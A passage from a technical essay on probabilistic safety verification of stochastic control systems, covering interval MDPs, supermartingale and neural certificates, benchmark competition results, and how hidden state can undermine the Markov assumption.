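Bounding the effect of randomness on a single decision is easier. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a network's output is safe when its input is random. Its largest reported example is a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The comparison for this example omits a standard method that repeatedly splits the input space, because nine inputs produce too many combinations. The bounds cover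 only one decision, but a landing takes many, and each changes the distribution of the next input.

### Dividing the space into cells

One way to bound the probabilities over a whole run is to replace the continuous system with an interval MDP:

1. Divide the space into cells. Each cell becomes a state, and one more state represents everything outside.
2. For each pair of cells and each action, compute the lowest and highest probability of moving from the first cell to the second, over all starting points in the first.
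3. Use the robust Bellman operator to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of success.
4. If the bounds are too far apart, use smaller cells and repeat.

Suppose a robot at position x moves to x + 1 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a cell covers all x between 0 and 1, the probability of landing between 1 and 2 ranges from 0.48 to 0.68, depending on x. If the cell covers only 0.4 to 0.6, the probability ranges from 0.67 to 0.68. The narrower cell gives a much tighter interval, but making cells five times narrower in each of seven dimensions multiplies their number by 5⁷, or about 78,000.

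The table shows how IntervalMDP.jl, a tool for building and solving these models, performed in the 2025 competition. The certified probability is the lower bound on success, averaged over the cells, and the gap is the average difference between the upper and lower bounds.

| System | Variables | Cells | Time | Certified probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot | 2 | 1,681 | 20 seconds | 99.98% | 0.02 points |
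| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 2,500 | 21 seconds | 29% | 64 points |
| Anaesthesia | 3 | 4,800 | 1 second | 34% | 66 points |
| Building temperature | 4 | 1,225 | 0.2 seconds | 6% | 25 points |
| Building temperature | 7 | 4.9 million | 2.2 hours | Almost 0 | Over 99.99 points |
| Vehicle | 7 | 157,500 | 31 hours | 0 | Not reported |

The tool's answer is almost exact for the patrol robot. For the seven-dimensional vehicle, it ran for hours and certified nothing useful. Its result of zero is partly due to the choice of grid, because no cell lay entirely inside the target region and so the tool could not guarantee that the vehicle had arrived.

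Another tool, SySCoRe, did much better on the seven-variable building. It replaced the model with a two-variable one and bounded the difference between them. With nine million cells, it took 71 seconds and certified a probability of about 97% for the best starting point. The reduction works because the requirement concerns the temperature of a single zone. The 2025 competition report warns that implementations disagree about the correct equations for this building, so the two results may not be for the same system.

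Nearly deterministic systems can be especially hard for cell-based methods. If the noise is tiny, the system may be certain to reach a given cell from one side of its current cell and certain to miss it from the other, which gives an interval from 0 to 1. Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, measure a related effect. They use a constant H that limits how fast the next state's probability density changes as the current state changes. For a one-variable linear system x' = ax + noise, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ,

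H = 2|a| / (σ√(2π)).

Halving the noise doubles H, so keeping the same error requires finer cells. In the cart-pole system that Kazemi and Soudjani use as an example, noise directly affects only one of the four variables, so the next state has no ordinary density and the constant H doesn't exist.

### Bounding the risk with a supermartingale

A supermartingale can bound the risk without computing the distribution at each step. Suppose a function V gives every state a number such that

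- V is never negative,
- V is at least 1 in every bad state,
- from any other state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its present value.

If V is 0.02 at the start, the probability of ever failing is at most 0.02. The proof stops each run when it first reaches a bad state and keeps V fixed from then on. The expected value of V never rises, so after n steps it is still at most 0.02. V is at least 1 on runs that have failed and at least 0 on the others, so its expected value is at least the probability of having failed. That probability is therefore at most 0.02. This holds for every n, so it also holds for an unlimited run.

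Suppose a robot is x steps from the edge of a cliff, and each move takes it one step away with probability 0.6 and one step closer with probability 0.4. Let V(x) = (2/3)ˣ. The expected value after a move is

0.6 × (2/3)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ˣ⁻¹ = (2/3)ˣ,

so the condition holds. V is 1 at the edge and about 0.017 ten steps away, so a robot that starts there has at most a 1.7% chance of ever falling. One line of algebra covers infinitely many states and an unlimited run.

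The true failure probability satisfies all three conditions. V can be larger than the true probability, so the verifier has some freedom in choosing it, but a V that is too large is useless. For example, setting V to 1 everywhere is always valid but shows only that the failure probability is at most 1.

If the system is certain to fail eventually, no V can start below 1. The designer can then set a deadline of T steps and let the expected value of V rise by at most c per step. By the same argument, the risk of failure by the deadline is at most V(start) + cT. With c = 10⁻⁷, a million steps add 0.1 to the bound.

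PRoTECT, another tool in the 2025 competition, searches for polynomials of this kind. In 1.9 seconds it found one for the three-variable anaesthesia model, with a reported probability of at least 95% that the model stays safe until the deadline. For another system, it reported a probability of at least 75% that three variables, each starting anywhere between −10 and 10, stay between −10.1 and 10.1 for five steps. This can't be right for the system as the competition report describes it, because one of the variables rises by 0.1 per step on average, with symmetric noise, so from 10 it has an even chance of passing 10.1 on the first step. Either the description or the certificate contains an error, so it is worth checking certificates with separate software.

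### Neural certificates

Polynomials are often too simple to describe where a complicated system is safe, so recent methods use a neural network for V. Training doesn't guarantee that V meets the conditions everywhere, so a verifier must check it. Most methods alternate between a learner that trains V and a verifier that either proves V is valid or returns states where it fails. The learner adds these states to its training data.

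Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, check the certificate V at the centre of each cell and use a bound on its steepness to extend the check to the rest of the cell. They scale V to be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in unsafe states, where ρ is the required probability of success. For ρ = 99.9999%, V must rise from at most 1 at the start to at least a million in the unsafe region, and a function that steep needs very small cells.

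They therefore train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. In their example with ρ = 99.99%, the cells can be more than 60 times wider in each dimension, so a two-dimensional problem needs at least 3,600 times fewer cells. They also found tighter bounds on how steep the networks can be. Together, these changes let them verify success probabilities as high as 99.9999%, or one failure in a million runs, without the three million trials if the model is known.

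The number of cells still grows exponentially with the dimension. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) study continuous-time systems. They compute the worst possible violation of the conditions in each cell and train the network to reduce the sum of these violations to zero. Once the sum is zero, the certificate is valid everywhere. They split only the worst cells and merge others where possible, but the method is practical only up to about five dimensions. An earlier continuous-time method had only two-dimensional examples.

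For systems with at least ten dimensions, Kong and colleagues check randomly sampled states instead. This shows with high confidence that the conditions hold except in a region of small total volume, where they may fail. But that region can still be wide, because in ten dimensions a cube with a quarter of the full width in every direction takes up only a millionth of the space. If a run enters the region, the bound on its risk no longer follows, so the ten-dimensional result is weaker than the five-dimensional one.

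A value function from reinforcement learning can also provide a certificate. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove this for policies that satisfy an LTL formula almost surely, under conditions that include a limit on how long progress takes. If the agent gets a reward of 1 at each step in a set of good states and future rewards are discounted by γ, then 1/(1 − γ) − Vπ is a valid certificate, where Vπ is the policy's value function. Ordinary training followed by a check could therefore replace a difficult search for a certificate, even in continuous spaces.

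However, the check may need very accurate values. If the agent takes up to H steps on average to reach a good state, the proof guarantees an expected fall of only (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹ per step. For γ = 0.99 and H = 100, this is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 100. Errors of that size in a neural network could hide the fall. The experiments avoid this problem by solving the equations directly on a small grid.

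The 2026 competition didn't update the comparison between tools for stochastic systems. The papers listed in EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026) include no report on stochastic models. Bu, Kundu and colleagues (2026) write in their *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that StochasticBarrier.jl, a tool for finding stochastic certificates, took part in the category for systems with piecewise constant dynamics.

### When hidden state looks like chance

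All these calculations rely on the Markov assumption. If the model's state leaves out a variable that affects transitions, a deterministic process can look random, and the computed risk can be badly wrong.

Suppose a vehicle's brakes fail in 1% of attempts, and it crashes if they fail three times in a row. A Markov model with independent failures gives a crash probability of one in a million. But suppose the condition of the pads fully determines the outcome of braking, so that the brakes always fail when the pads are wet and never when they are dry. If the pads are wet all day on one day in 100, the true crash probability is 1%, which is 10,000 times higher.

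A designer can look for hidden state by testing whether the past helps predict the next step. In the Markov model, the brakes have a 1% chance of failing on every attempt, but in the data they always fail again after a failure. Adding the previous outcome to the state corrects the prediction here. Other causes may require a longer history, and with N possible observations, remembering the last k can take Nᵏ states.

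Dividing a space into cells also hides the exact position within each cell. An interval MDP accounts for this because its intervals cover the transition probabilities from every position in the cell. Frequencies from recorded runs depend on which positions the recorded controller visited, so they may not hold for a new controller, which may visit others.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) bounds the probability of failure using recorded runs grouped into abstract states. Its main test of accuracy is a 7-by-7 grid where the Markov assumption holds and the true probabilities are known; a separate experiment examines that assumption. On the grid, the certified bounds were correct for all 100 datasets at each sample size, but they were loose even on a problem this small. With 12,000 recorded episodes per dataset,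 the bound on the probability of reaching the forbidden area within 16 steps was about 0.074, roughly nine times the true value of about 0.008.

### What would show that quantitative verification scales

A convincing result could start from a system that deterministic tools already handle, such as the 12-variable quadrotor, and add realistic random gusts. The verifier would have to give lower and upper bounds on the probability of a crash over a whole flight, with no unchecked region. The gap between the bounds would also have to be small relative to the risk. An upper bound of 10⁻⁴ can't show that a drone meets a limit of 10⁻⁶, even if its true risk is far lower.

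Success on a single large example could depend on a special structure, as it did with the building model. It would be more informative to add variables to the same system one at a time and report how the running time and the gap between the bounds grow. The competition already has a suitable family of models, the integrator chain, with up to 50 variables, but the two tools that ran it in 2025 used versions with two and three variables.

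The model also has to match the real system. Failures that occur once in a million trials are too rare to count in the field, but engineers can choose harsher conditions in which the predicted rate is one in 1,000. They should see about 30 failures in 30,000 independent trials. A count near 30 would support the model in those conditions, while a much higher count would show that it is wrong. Even if the count matches, the rarest failures may have causes that never appear in 30,000 trials.
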